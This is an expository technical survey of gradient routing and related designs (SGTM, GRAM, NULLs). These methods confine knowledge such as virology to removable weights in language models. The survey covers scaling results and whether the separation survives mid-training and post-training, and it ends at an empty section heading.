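# Scaling gradient routing to frontier pretraining and keeping it intact through post-training

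## What gradient routing does and which training stages follow it

Gradient routing trains a neural network so that whatever it learns from certain data goes into weights chosen beforehand. The developer can later delete those weights, which should remove the knowledge while the rest of the model keeps working. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and tested it on small models. The largest published test in pretraining, the stage at which a language model picks up most of its knowledge, has since reached 5 billion weights. Companies build far larger models and put them through several more rounds of training after pretraining. It is not obvious that the separation would survive either the larger scale or the later training.

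### Weights, gradients and blocks

A language model is a calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A lower loss means better predictions.

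Training repeats two passes. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions, which are used to compute the loss. In the backward pass, backpropagation works back from the loss through the calculation to find the gradient. The gradient gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. An optimizer then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the step.

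Most current language models are Transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has an attention part, which lets the calculation at one token use information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately through a layer of thousands of hidden units. Both parts add their output to a running vector for each token, which later blocks read. Ordinary training doesn't control where in the network the model stores what it learns. What it learns from a virology paper can end up in any unit of any block, mixed in with grammar and chemistry, so developers can't simply cut it out later.

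### Why a developer would want to delete knowledge

Some knowledge can be used for both good and harm. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the examples of virology, which helps with both making vaccines and designing pathogens, and cybersecurity, which helps with both patching software and breaking into it. Developers now train models to refuse harmful requests and run classifiers, separate models that screen inputs and outputs. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) argues that these measures leave the capability itself intact, so an attacker whose prompt gets past them has full access to it. Developers must also retune the measures for every release.

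Data filtering is more thorough, because the developer leaves the unwanted text out of training. But this withholds the material from every user. A vetted biosecurity laboratory that needs the virology would need a second model, trained from scratch on different data, and each further combination of permitted subjects would need another. The filter also has to be accurate over trillions of tokens. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology text, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. Using it would discard more than 8% of the training data, most of it harmless.

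A third approach, unlearning, alters a finished model so that it performs badly on the unwanted subject. It takes little compute, but it tends to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a small amount of further training on the subject usually brings it back.

Gradient routing lets a model learn everything, but the developer decides where in the model that learning happens. In *Gradient Routing*, a short talk on work he had supervised, Turner (2024) said, "We let it happen, but we try to control where it happens." The obvious alternative is to penalize the model whenever it shows the unwanted ability. Turner worried that the model might then keep the ability and stop showing it only in situations where the penalty applied.

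### The 2024 method

The forward pass stays as it was. What changes is the backward pass, where a mask that depends on the data scales the gradient up, down or to zero along chosen paths. Write $v$ for one step of the calculation and $u$ for each later step that takes $v$'s output as input. For a data point $z$, the routed gradient is

$$\frac{\tilde{\partial} L(z)}{\tilde{\partial} v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{(v,u)}(z)\, \frac{\tilde{\partial} L(z)}{\tilde{\partial} u}\, \frac{\partial u(z)}{\partial v}$$

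where $L$ is the loss and the numbers $\alpha$ are the mask. If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. If $\alpha$ is 0 on some path, the data point $z$ teaches nothing along it.

In code this takes a single line, using an operation called stop-gradient, which passes a value forward unchanged but lets no gradient come back through it. With $a$ for a layer's output and $m$ for the mask, the layer hands on $m \cdot a + (1-m) \cdot \text{stopgrad}(a)$. The sum always equals $a$, so the predictions are the same as without routing. The gradient, however, comes back multiplied by $m$. (Masking outputs in this way still lets some updates through to the weights that write a layer's result back into the running vector, which is one reason why Shilov and colleagues later masked the gradients of the weights themselves.)

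To remove knowledge from a model, Cloud and colleagues use the mask in a three-step method called Expand, Route, Ablate. They first add extra units to some layers of an untrained model. These units are the removable part, and all the other weights are the core. They then train the model from scratch on all the data, using the mask to steer what it learns from the routed data into the removable part. Finally, they delete the extra units and train the model normally for a few steps to repair the damage.

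The most thorough test used a 28-million-parameter model and 400,000 simple children's stories. The fifth of the stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodland served as the routed data, and five layers got 64 extra units each. Routing depended on how much more often each token appeared in the forest stories than elsewhere, so "tree" went fully to the new units, "bird" only partly and "the" not at all. For fully routed tokens, the mask on the old units in those layers was −0.75, which pushed those units away from predicting the tokens.

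Cloud and colleagues then retrained each model on 64 forest stories to see how much came back. When every forest story was labelled, data filtering held up best. An unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of the subject looked strongest before the retraining but then lost most of its effect. Gradient routing, once corrected for the general harm it had done, performed about as well as that unlearning method. When some of the forest stories were unlabelled, gradient routing removed more than filtering, which lets unlabelled stories into training as ordinary text.

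Cloud and colleagues propose absorption as the explanation. The labelled examples build features in the removable part that are useful for the whole subject. Those features also help predict the unlabelled examples, which reduces the error there and leaves little pressure for the core to learn the same thing again. A separate experiment fits this account. In a model of 303 million parameters, they routed a single token, "California", to one entry of the running vector. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that entry included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, none of which they had routed.

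The ablated model also performed worse on all the other stories, and the drop grew with the amount of data routed. Even on a prompt unrelated to trees, it wrote "They looked man looked away from a big, searching for a toy." A control model with the same extra units and the same deletion but no routing barely got worse, so the routing caused the drop.

The paper's virology experiment tested gradient routing at a larger scale and in a setting closer to its real use. The model had 0.7 billion parameters and 20 layers. It trained on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text, plus roughly half of a collection of papers relevant to bioweapons to ensure that it was exposed to the subject. The experiment routed only 20 tokens, including "virus", "RNA", "vaccine" and "influenza", to 80 MLP units in each of the first eight layers.

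Ablation alone raised the loss more on general text (by 1.939) than on virology text (by 1.687), so the core had evidently come to depend on units meant to hold only virology. Cloud and colleagues repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general text, then retrained it for 20 steps on two virology examples and took the lowest loss reached. The loss was then 0.182 above its original level on virology and 0.032 above it on general text, which means the model gave the correct next token about 17% less probability on virology and 3% less on general text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens reduced the virology increase only to 0.171, so the damage was not limited to those tokens.

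The effect is real but small, and the comparison is not quite even. The repair used about 4 million tokens of varied text, while the virology retraining repeated the same two examples, so one would expect the repair to restore more. The experiment is mainly of historical interest. It showed that routing a handful of tokens could affect a reasonably large model's performance on a whole subject. Cloud and colleagues list sensitivity to settings (which data to route, where, and with what mask) as a limitation. They also note that some wanted and unwanted abilities may overlap so much that removing one harms the other by any method. Their paper also includes a reinforcement learning experiment in a 5 × 5 grid, with a model of 273,000 parameters according to *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026).

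### What happens to the weights after pretraining

All of these language models stopped after pretraining, which is about halfway through making a commercial model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, says that pretraining produces a base model that is generally not yet fit for practical use. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) illustrates the usual order of stages: 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining, about 100 billion of mid-training, an extension of how much text the model can take in, then instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

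Pretraining starts from random weights and trains all of them. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of fully open models, pretraining used 15.1 trillion tokens and most of the computing power. A model trained with gradient routing would acquire its separation during this stage.

Continued pretraining, which most developers now call mid-training, keeps the next-token objective but changes the data. The K2-Horizon flagship, with 375 billion parameters, went through about 1.9 trillion tokens of it, weighted towards long documents, reasoning and code. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) describes a run of 500 billion tokens. Most of the data was software-engineering material, a tenth was records of AI agents at work, and a fifth was text replayed from pretraining so that the model would not forget what it had learned.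 This stage can change every weight again, through the same kind of learning that put the knowledge there. If the pretraining text included virology, the replayed text may too, and the developer must then route it again or filter it out.

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on worked examples of good answers. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after each training stage and found that supervised fine-tuning changed 85% to 94% of the weights.

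In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a person, a program or another model scores them, and the optimizer makes the successful ones more likely. This changes far fewer weights. In the same comparison, 68.5% to 96% of the weights stayed the same across several model families and algorithms, including preference tuning. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) attributes this apparent sparsity to a bias in where the updates go and to limited numerical precision, which hides the smallest updates. For gradient routing, the location of the changes matters more than their number. Mukherjee and colleagues found changes in nearly every weight matrix in every layer, so reinforcement learning would alter both a removable part that runs through all the layers and the core around it. Neither stage keeps updates within a boundary set during pretraining unless the developer enforces it again.

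The order of the stages also varies. For the K2-Horizon flagship, reinforcement learning came first and produced five specialist copies of the model, for tasks such as search and tool use. The developers merged the five copies' weights into one model, then finished with supervised fine-tuning on 330 billion tokens, about 25 times as much text as the 2024 virology model was trained on in total. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning risks erasing what the model just learned, and attributes this to fine-tuning's much larger updates. These updates would not necessarily also erase the separation between the core and the removable part, because how far the weights move is a poor guide to whether virology knowledge moves with them.

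Roland and colleagues, who ran the 5-billion-parameter test, list instruction tuning of a routed model among the open problems. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not applied the method to any production model. Developers have since used routing on larger models, at 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning, but they started from models that were already trained. For a model routed from the first step of pretraining, it is not yet settled whether localization, the dependence of a capability on the removable part, holds as models grow towards frontier size, or whether it holds through continued pretraining, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

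## Ways of confining what a model learns to chosen weights

How well a separation survives later training depends partly on how the developer made it. The four main designs published since 2024 differ in which weights the model uses to make its predictions, which weights the optimizer then updates, and what the developer deletes at the end.

### Masking the signal between layers

Cloud and colleagues' 2024 method uses every weight in the forward pass on every text. For routed data, a mask changes the gradient at the outputs of the core's hidden units. The developer deletes the removable units after training.

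The method's main weaknesses come from where the mask sits. An MLP multiplies its input $x$ by a first weight matrix $W_1$, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to get the activations $a$ of the hidden units, and multiplies those by a second matrix $W_2$ to get its output $y$:

$$a = \sigma(W_1 x), \qquad y = W_2\, a$$

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$, and $m$ the mask on the hidden units. Backpropagation then gives

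$$\frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} W_2} = g\,a^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} W_1} = d\,x^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} x} = W_1^{\top} d$$

$$\text{with} \quad d = m \odot (W_2^{\top} g) \odot \sigma'(W_1 x)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The mask is part of $d$, so it protects $W_1$ as intended. It is missing from the gradient for $W_2$, because the gradient reaches $W_2$ before it reaches the mask. A virology text therefore still changes the weights through which the core's hidden units write their results, and knowledge leaks into the core.

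The last term, $W_1^{\top} d$, causes a different problem. It is the gradient that the MLP passes back to all the earlier layers, and the mask removes part of it. The weights in those layers, including the removable ones, then get an update that ignores how the masked units respond to their input. That update may no longer point in a direction that lowers the loss.

Some layers of the 2024 models had no mask, so they learned from the routed text as usual. The negative mask in the forest-story model added a complication that Cloud and colleagues call an "internal tug of war". The old units learn to make the routed tokens less likely while the new units learn to make them more likely, so deleting the new units would raise the loss on those tokens even if no knowledge had moved. The group's preliminary measurements suggest that this was not the main effect. Compared with a model that had never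 seen a forest story, the ablated model did worse on the unrouted forest-story tokens and better on the routed ones.

Shilov and colleagues, who pointed out the leak and the disturbance, also measured how much the 2024 method hurts training. They trained models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. By the end of training, the model trained with the 2024 method had only reached the losses that a model trained without the biology articles reached about a fifth of the way through its run. They gave every method the same number of removable units, and the 2024 method is sensitive to such choices, so better tuning might narrow the gap, though it is large.

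### Masking the gradients of the weights

Shilov and colleagues' own design, selective gradient masking (SGTM), dates from December 2025 and moves the mask to the end of the backward pass. Backpropagation computes the ordinary gradient for every weight, and the training code then sets the core's gradients to zero just before the optimizer updates the weights. The removable weights therefore get the same gradient as in normal training, and the core's share of $W_2$ does not change.

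SGTM sets aside part of every block in a model of normal size, without adding units. In the Wikipedia model, it set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP hidden units in each block, along with all the weights into and out of them. Based on the model's dimensions, this comes to about 4.2 million weights across all blocks, or 1.7% of the model's total. The embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, belong to the core by default.

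The label on a text determines which weights it updates. Text labelled as belonging to the routed subject runs through the whole model but updates only the removable part. Unlabelled text runs through and updates the whole model, as in ordinary training. For text labelled safe to keep, the removable part's weights are treated as zero during the forward pass, so its units output nothing and receive no gradient, and only the core changes. After training, the developer permanently sets the removable part to zero.

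Running some text with the removable part off is meant to prevent co-adaptation, in which the core comes to rely on units that the developer will later delete. The 2024 method lacked this step and needed a repair afterwards. In the Wikipedia experiment, however, only a tenth of the non-biology text was run this way. The rest counted as unlabelled, so the removable part also learned from a lot of text about history and sport.

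Shilov and colleagues also tried weaker masking. Letting routed text update the MLP and attention output weights, or everything except the first MLP matrix, led to lower loss on general text. But more biology knowledge remained after ablation, and the overall trade-off was worse than with full masking.

Under full masking, the Wikipedia model was poor at biology even with the removable part still in place. An ordinary model could have predicted biology text equally well with only 15% of the compute. The labelled biology text could change only 1.7% of the weights, which is probably too few to hold what the model would normally learn from it. Poor performance at biology doesn't matter to a developer who only wants the knowledge gone, but it defeats the purpose for one who wants to offer the full version to a vetted laboratory.

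A looser setting did better here. It had 256 removable units per layer, and all text could update the embeddings and the MLP output weights. The full model predicted biology as well as an ordinary model trained with 70% of the compute. After ablation, this figure fell to 12%, compared with 5% for data filtering, so the looser setting also left somewhat more biology in the core.

### One module for each subject

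Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), published in July 2026, is a design for developers who want both versions. Roland and colleagues keep the ordinary MLP in every block and put a small extra MLP, called an auxiliary module, beside it for each restricted subject. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever ones are on:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ is the layer's input, $E_1$ is the core MLP, and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules. Each $m_i$ is a switch, 1 for on and 0 for off. $m_1$ is always 1, and during training the label on the text sets the other switches. The conference abstract by Roland and colleagues uses an earlier name, gradient-routed mixture-of-experts, which is a little misleading because in a normal mixture-of-experts model a learned router picks a few MLPs for each token, and nobody decides in advance what each one will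 hold.

Everything outside the modules belongs to the core, including all the attention heads. Cloud and colleagues had tried routing to attention heads and found that deleting them did a lot of general damage.

The core and each module use separate copies of AdamW, a standard optimizer. AdamW moves each weight according to a running average of its recent gradients and also shrinks it slightly at every step, so a weight can change even when its gradient is zero. With separate copies, the training code can skip a module's step and leave its weights unchanged.

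Three settings control the training. The auxiliary factor is how often the model trains on a restricted subject, relative to that subject's natural share of the data. The auxiliary spread is the probability that a batch of restricted text updates the core as well as its own module. The core robustness is the probability that a batch of general text runs with one randomly chosen module switched on, in which case that module is updated too. Like SGTM's forward pass with the removable part off, this last setting trains the core to work both with and without the modules. When a batch has no label, every module runs and all the weights are updated.

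To serve a customer, the developer picks a capability profile, the set of modules to leave on. Four modules give 16 profiles from one training run. When the data is fully labelled, training never has all the modules on at once, yet Roland and colleagues found that the finished model worked just as well with all of them on. They also turned a single module up gradually from zero to full strength. Performance on that module's subject recovered to the ordinary model's level, while performance on general text stayed the same.

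### A virology batch and a general batch

GRAM's 800-million-parameter model, for example, has 24 blocks, each with a core MLP of 6,400 hidden units and four modules of 640. The modules are for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stands in for specialized code. Each module has 49.2 million weights across all the blocks. The training data was 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each restricted subject. The auxiliary spread was 0.5, the core robustness 0.2, and the auxiliary factor for virology 3, so the model trained on the virology text about three times.

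Suppose the next batch is 672 passages from virology papers. The core and the virology module run, and the other three modules are off, so nothing in the batch can change them. The batch always updates the virology module's weights, and there is roughly a 50% chance that it also updates the core's weights. If it does, the attention heads, the embeddings and the core MLP all learn from the virology papers.

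When the batch is general web text, the core runs alone four times out of five, and training updates only the core. The other fifth of the time, one of the four modules, such as the one for nuclear physics, runs alongside the core, and training updates both.

| Batch | What runs forward | Which weights move | Rough number of batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | Core and virology module | Virology module only | 85 |
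| Virology | Core and virology module | Virology module and core | 85 |
| General | Core only | Core only | 18,000 |
| General | Core and one random module | Core and that module | 4,500 |

The last column is calculated from the token totals and the batch size. The virology module trains on about 170 batches of virology and about 1,100 batches of general text. Even so, it specializes in virology, presumably because the core is always on. The core sees all the general text and can learn it without the module, which leaves the module little to add except virology.

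The core learns directly from about 85 batches of virology, or nearly 60 million tokens, which is more than the whole collection once through. A model trained on filtered data would have seen none of it. GRAM's separation therefore depends on the module being on for every virology batch and taking up most of what there is to learn, much as in absorption, rather than on keeping virology text away from the core. Roland and colleagues call the core's exposure "largely benign" because the core is so large and GRAM allows the exposure by design. In their tests at this size, the ablated model was about as poor at the removed subjects as a filtered model.

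### What the settings trade away

Roland and colleagues measured the effect of the settings on a much smaller model, using a score called the compute ratio. They first train an ordinary model on all the data and fit a curve $L(s)$ to its loss after $s$ training steps. For another model with loss $\ell$ on some subject, the compute ratio is

$$\text{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell)}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{baseline}})}$$

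where $\ell_{\text{baseline}}$ is the ordinary model's final loss on that subject. A ratio of 0.8 means that the ordinary model had reached the same loss 80% of the way through its training. The fitted curve has no lower limit, so a model that beats the ordinary one scores above 1.

The data was two million simple children's stories, written by a language model and sorted into 48 topics. Four of the topics were restricted: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. The model had 26 million parameters. Its core MLP was 1,856 units wide and each module was 192, so the core and one module together were as wide as the ordinary model's MLP. For comparison, Roland and colleagues trained five models on filtered data, one on data with no restricted topics and four on data with one restricted topic each.

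GRAM came very close to those five models. It scored 0.95 on the topics that were switched on, against 0.96 for filtering, and 0.94 on the general stories, against 0.96. On the topics that were switched off, it scored 0.77 and filtering scored 0.78. In this test, a score of about 0.78 means complete removal. A model that was never trained on text about aliens can still predict most of the words in a story about them, because most of the words are ordinary English.

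The difference is clearer in the model's stories. In one prompt, a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a whirring noise outside. The model wrote that he found a small glowing alien in his yard when the alien module was on, and that he saw tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

Roland and colleagues also tested relearning by briefly fine-tuning each model on the topics it lacked. The GRAM model rose to 0.86 and the filtered model to 0.87. A model trained normally and then put through unlearning rose from 0.84 to 0.98, recovering almost everything it had lost.

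They also tested DEMix, an older design that gives every domain its own MLP of equal size and runs only that domain's MLP. It scored just 0.25 on the general stories and 0.18 on the retained topics. They attribute the low scores to each MLP having to learn basic English separately, from a small share of the data. This makes sense for the restricted topics but is less convincing for the general score, since the general MLP had 44 of the 48 topics to learn from.

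On the same stories, Roland and colleagues fixed the core robustness at 0.5 and raised the auxiliary spread from 0, where restricted text never updates the core, to 1, where it always does. The general score rose from 0.90 to 0.97 and the score on retained topics from 0.88 to 1.04. But the score on removed topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89 before the relearning test and from 0.78 to 0.97 after it. At a spread of 1, brief fine-tuning therefore restored nearly all of what ablation had removed. A lower spread removes the restricted topics more thoroughly, but it also makes the model worse on retained topics and general text.

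With core robustness set to 0, the modules never saw general text, and turning one on lowered the general score from 0.98 to 0.87. At 1, a module was on for every batch of general text, and the core came to depend on having one, so its score with all modules off fell to 0.79. Between 0.4 and 0.8, the score was about 0.93 with or without a module. Raising core robustness also weakened specialization, with the score on retained topics falling from 1.05 to 0.92 as the setting went from 0 to 1.

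Roland and colleagues recommend a spread of 0.3 to 0.5 and a core robustness of 0.2 to 0.5. The 800-million-parameter model uses 0.5 and 0.2, which improves performance on its subjects but reduces separation. It is hard to tell by how much, because they ran the sweep only on the stories. Alien encounters overlap less with other children's stories than virology does with the rest of biology, and the best settings could well differ for subjects that overlap more.

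The number of topics seems to matter less. When Roland and colleagues went from 4 restricted topics to 20, the general score stayed near 0.88 and the retained topics scored between 0.89 and 0.91. The removed topics scored between 0.65 and 0.74, and up to 0.84 after relearning, with higher scores when there were more topics. Roland and colleagues attribute this rise to each topic having less text, because the restricted topics together always made up a fifth of the training data. Still, at the highest score after relearning, a removed topic is only about 0.05 below a retained one.

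### What kind of module, and how to batch the data

The shape of the modules hardly matters. Roland and colleagues replaced the small MLPs with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are pairs of thin matrices whose product is added to an existing weight matrix. At 100 million parameters and with equal numbers of weights, the two gave similar results. This is useful because adapters are the easier choice for an existing model. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* uses them as the removable part in reinforcement learning. The training procedure did make a difference in Roland and colleagues' work, where modules trained with the core from the start behaved differently from modules added to a finished core.

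Batching matters because gradients can't be separated by label once they have been summed. A large batch doesn't fit in memory at once, so developers run it in pieces, add up the gradients and update the weights once at the end. If the pieces have different labels, such as general text and virology, their gradients end up in the same sum.

For models below 5 billion parameters, Roland and colleagues mostly kept each batch to a single label, but they later found a way to mix labels within a batch. If a module should run on a piece of the batch without learning from it, the code runs a detached copy of the module's weights. The copy produces the same output and passes the gradient back to earlier layers, but the real weights receive no gradient from that piece. At 200 million parameters, with one run of each kind, mixing the labels raised the score on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and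 left the removed subjects at about 0.7. This effect on the retained subjects was larger than the effect of the whole range of the auxiliary spread on the stories. Roland and colleagues believe that general text had been diluting what the modules learned, but they have not confirmed it.

### A set of neurons for every document

GRAM needs a separate module for each subject, which is practical for four subjects or 20 but not for millions. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, June 2026) introduces NULLs, a design intended to allow any single document to be removed, for example after a copyright claim or a privacy request.

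Each MLP has a group of shared neurons (hidden units) that are always on and a much larger pool of "sink" neurons that are mostly off. Each source, such as an article, gets its own small selection from the pool. A pseudo-random number generator seeded with the source's identifier makes the selection, so the same article always gets the same neurons without a stored list. In the forward pass, the shared neurons and the article's own sinks run, and the rest of the pool outputs zero. The backward pass is unmodified. Neurons that were off receive no gradient, and everything else learns.

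Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with one billion parameters on about six million Wikipedia articles, treating each article as a separate source. Every layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sink neurons, of which 100 were on for any one article. Two articles therefore share only one or two sinks on average. But each sink is on for around 75,000 articles, so an article is identified by its combination of sinks rather than by any single one.

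Nothing in this design blocks an article's facts from entering the shared neurons. Ghosal and colleagues explain the separation by interference. The shared neurons learn from every article, so updates from other articles keep disturbing what they learn from any one. An article's sinks are active for only a small fraction of the other articles, so they fit its particular facts sooner. Once they have, no error remains to push the shared neurons towards those facts, and any trace of the facts there fades. Facts that appear in many articles do build up in the shared neurons, because many sources reinforce them. This explanation resembles absorption, but SGTM and GRAM also block some of the updates, whereas here interference has to account for the whole separation.

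The developer removes an article by no longer using the sinks selected for it. Ghosal and colleagues tested this by running the sinks of the most similar other article instead, then checking whether the model still ranked the right answer above plausible wrong ones in fill-in-the-blank questions. The model mostly lost the facts that only the removed article contained, but kept those that other articles shared or that a model retrained without the article could still work out. Two standard unlearning methods damaged the shared facts about as fast as the facts unique to the article. On four general benchmarks, the model averaged 0.560, against 0.555 for an ordinary model of the same size.

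The experiments all withheld the selection and left the weights in place, which is fine for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. But anyone who had the weights and knew the selection rule could switch the article back on. Ghosal and colleagues mention zeroing an article's sinks as a permanent alternative, but those neurons also serve other articles. By simple probability, deleting 55 articles this way would zero about half of the pool.

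When Ghosal and colleagues made the pool of sinks smaller, so that articles had more sinks in common, slightly more of each article's knowledge leaked into the shared neurons. Giving each article more sinks let the model learn more from it and had no consistent effect on removal.

The design has a more basic limitation for dual-use knowledge, because it is meant to keep whatever many sources have in common, and the important facts of virology appear in thousands of papers. A developer would have to group all the virology text into one source before training. Ghosal and colleagues tried something similar by treating the seven Harry Potter books as a single source among 5,000 clusters of web text. With the books' sinks turned off, the model predicted their text no better than a model that had never seen them. The researchers have no solution yet for a request that doesn't match the sources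 chosen before training.

This kind of model also needs a way to select sinks for each prompt. Ghosal and colleagues' version compares the prompt with each source and switches on the sinks for the closest match, so a question that draws on two articles gets the sinks of only one. Post-training, which they have not tried, raises the same problem. Instruction-tuning examples don't come from any of the original sources, so it is unclear which sinks should be on while the model learns from them. Ghosal and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the training objective to preserve the existing separation.

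## What happens to the separation as models grow

A separation that holds in a small model could weaken in a larger one, because a larger core has more room to learn the routed subject. Roland and colleagues trained GRAM models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and Shilov and colleagues measured leakage into the core of SGTM models with 8 million to 64 million parameters. Both groups found that the separation improves with size, at least relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Ghosal and colleagues trained their per-document design at only one size.

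### Reading a compute ratio

GRAM's scaling results are all compute ratios, the score already used for the children's stories. The curve behind the score is a power law, which Roland and colleagues fitted to about 100 measurements of the ordinary model's loss on each subject:

$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

Here $s$ is the training step, and $A$, $s_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted for each subject and model size. The ordinary 800-million-parameter model trained for roughly 24,000 steps. If an ablated model of that size scores 0.5 on cybersecurity, it predicts cybersecurity text about as well as the ordinary model did after 12,000 steps, halfway through its run.

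Loss falls slowly late in training, so a small difference in loss makes a large difference in the ratio. A ratio of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the ablated model has half the ordinary model's ability. If, for illustration, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $s_0$ is negligible, a ratio of 0.5 corresponds to a loss only 7% higher. If the ordinary model's loss were 2.5, the ablated model's would be about 2.68, and it would typically give the correct next token 16% less probability.

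Shilov and colleagues also convert loss into compute, but they fit their curve to the final losses of four models of different sizes rather than to one model's progress. Their percentages therefore can't be compared directly with GRAM's ratios.

### GRAM from 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Each model in the GRAM study was trained on its data once, at about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio, called Chinchilla-optimal, gives roughly the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. From the smallest model to the largest, the general data grew from 0.96 billion tokens to 99.4 billion. The four restricted subjects always totaled 1% of that, and virology, one of the four, grew from about 2.4 million tokens to 250 million. Each module had roughly a tenth as many weights as the ordinary model's MLPs, or 351 million at the largest size.

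At every model size, Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with a model trained on filtered data and with low-rank adapters. For the adapters, they trained a core without any restricted text, froze it, and then trained one adapter per subject, each with as many weights as a GRAM module. All the scores are for the profile with virology on and the other subjects off, so the score for removed subjects is an average over cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code.

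The table gives the scores from Roland and colleagues' project page, with GRAM first and data filtering second.

| Parameters | General text | Virology (on) | Removed subjects | Removed subjects after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.67 | 1.09 / 1.05 |
| 100 million | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.95 / 0.92 | 0.60 / 0.58 | 0.99 / 0.95 |
| 200 million | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.96 / 0.93 | 0.57 / 0.54 | 0.84 / 0.79 |
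| 400 million | 0.91 / 0.94 | 0.98 / 0.89 | 0.52 / 0.50 | 0.72 / 0.66 |
| 800 million | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.91 | 0.49 / 0.49 | 0.61 / 0.58 |
| 2 billion | 0.94 / 0.97 | 1.02 / 0.96 | 0.43 / 0.43 | 0.50 / 0.47 |
| 5 billion | 0.96 / 0.98 | 1.51 / 1.01 | 0.42 / 0.42 | 0.45 / 0.45 |

As models grow, the removed score falls from 0.70 to 0.42, while the score on general text stays between 0.90 and 0.96. The filtered model's removed score falls almost as far without any routing, so most of the decline would occur in any model that hasn't trained on the subject.

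The gap between GRAM and filtering is a better measure of the routing itself. On the removed subjects, GRAM was 0.04 worse than filtering at 50 million parameters and less than 0.01 worse from 800 million upwards. After relearning, the gap rose to 0.06 at 400 million and then disappeared at 5 billion.

If the 5-billion-parameter model used the same settings as the 800-million one, its core trained directly on roughly 370 million tokens of cybersecurity papers. The filtered model had seen none of them, yet the two had practically the same average score, both before and after relearning. This is the best evidence so far that routing can still work in a larger model.

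The adapters did just as well. From the smallest model to the largest, their removed score fell from 0.65 to 0.41 and their relearned score from 1.02 to 0.44, both slightly better than filtering. Their virology score rose from 0.90 to 1.05. Their general text score ranged from 0.88 to 0.95, a little below GRAM's at every size. The scaling study therefore gives no reason to prefer routing over training a filtered model and adding the subjects afterwards.

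GRAM did better in two other tests, but each was run at only one model size. One involved missing labels, and in the other, Roland and colleagues switched on all four subjects at once in an 800-million-parameter model. GRAM's virology score fell from 0.99 to 0.95 and its general score from 0.96 to 0.90. The adapters' scores fell much further, from 0.95 on both to 0.78 on virology and 0.76 on general text. Roland and colleagues can't yet explain the difference or say whether it persists in larger models. They also note that their setting suits adapters, because there was little restricted text and each model made only one pass through the data. Adapters may not have the capacity for more text or more passes.

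### Why the gap widens

Roland and colleagues offer an explanation that they call speculative. Early in training, a model improves on every subject at once by learning grammar, common words and the general form of a scientific paper, all of which it can learn from general text. A small model spends most of its training on these things, so a filtered model keeps up with it for most of the run, even on the filtered subject. A large model learns them early, and more of its later progress on cybersecurity comes from learning cybersecurity itself. The filtered model can't make that progress, so it matches the ordinary model only at an earlier point in the run.

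The results for single subjects fit this account. At 800 million parameters, with only the virology module on, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. The general data contained no Lisp, so the core processed it only in the Lisp batches, and Lisp's notation looks different from that of most other programming languages. But the general data included scientific papers, educational web pages and a lot of other code, from which a model can learn much of what it needs to predict a cybersecurity paper.

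The scaling curve averages the three removed subjects, so it doesn't show these differences. At 5 billion parameters the average was 0.42. If Lisp, the only one of the three that isn't dangerous, still scored between 0 and 0.07, the other two must have averaged about 0.6. On the dangerous subjects, then, the ablated 5-billion-parameter model was probably about as good as the ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. The separation was still better than at 800 million parameters, where the same two subjects averaged 0.7.

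The scaling results include no curve for removing virology, the only subject that stayed on in all of them. On their project page, Roland and colleagues nevertheless describe the widening gap as a gap on virology. At 800 million parameters, the average over all the profiles suggests a score of roughly 0.69 for virology with its module off, so virology probably behaves more like nuclear physics than like Lisp.

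### Leakage in SGTM

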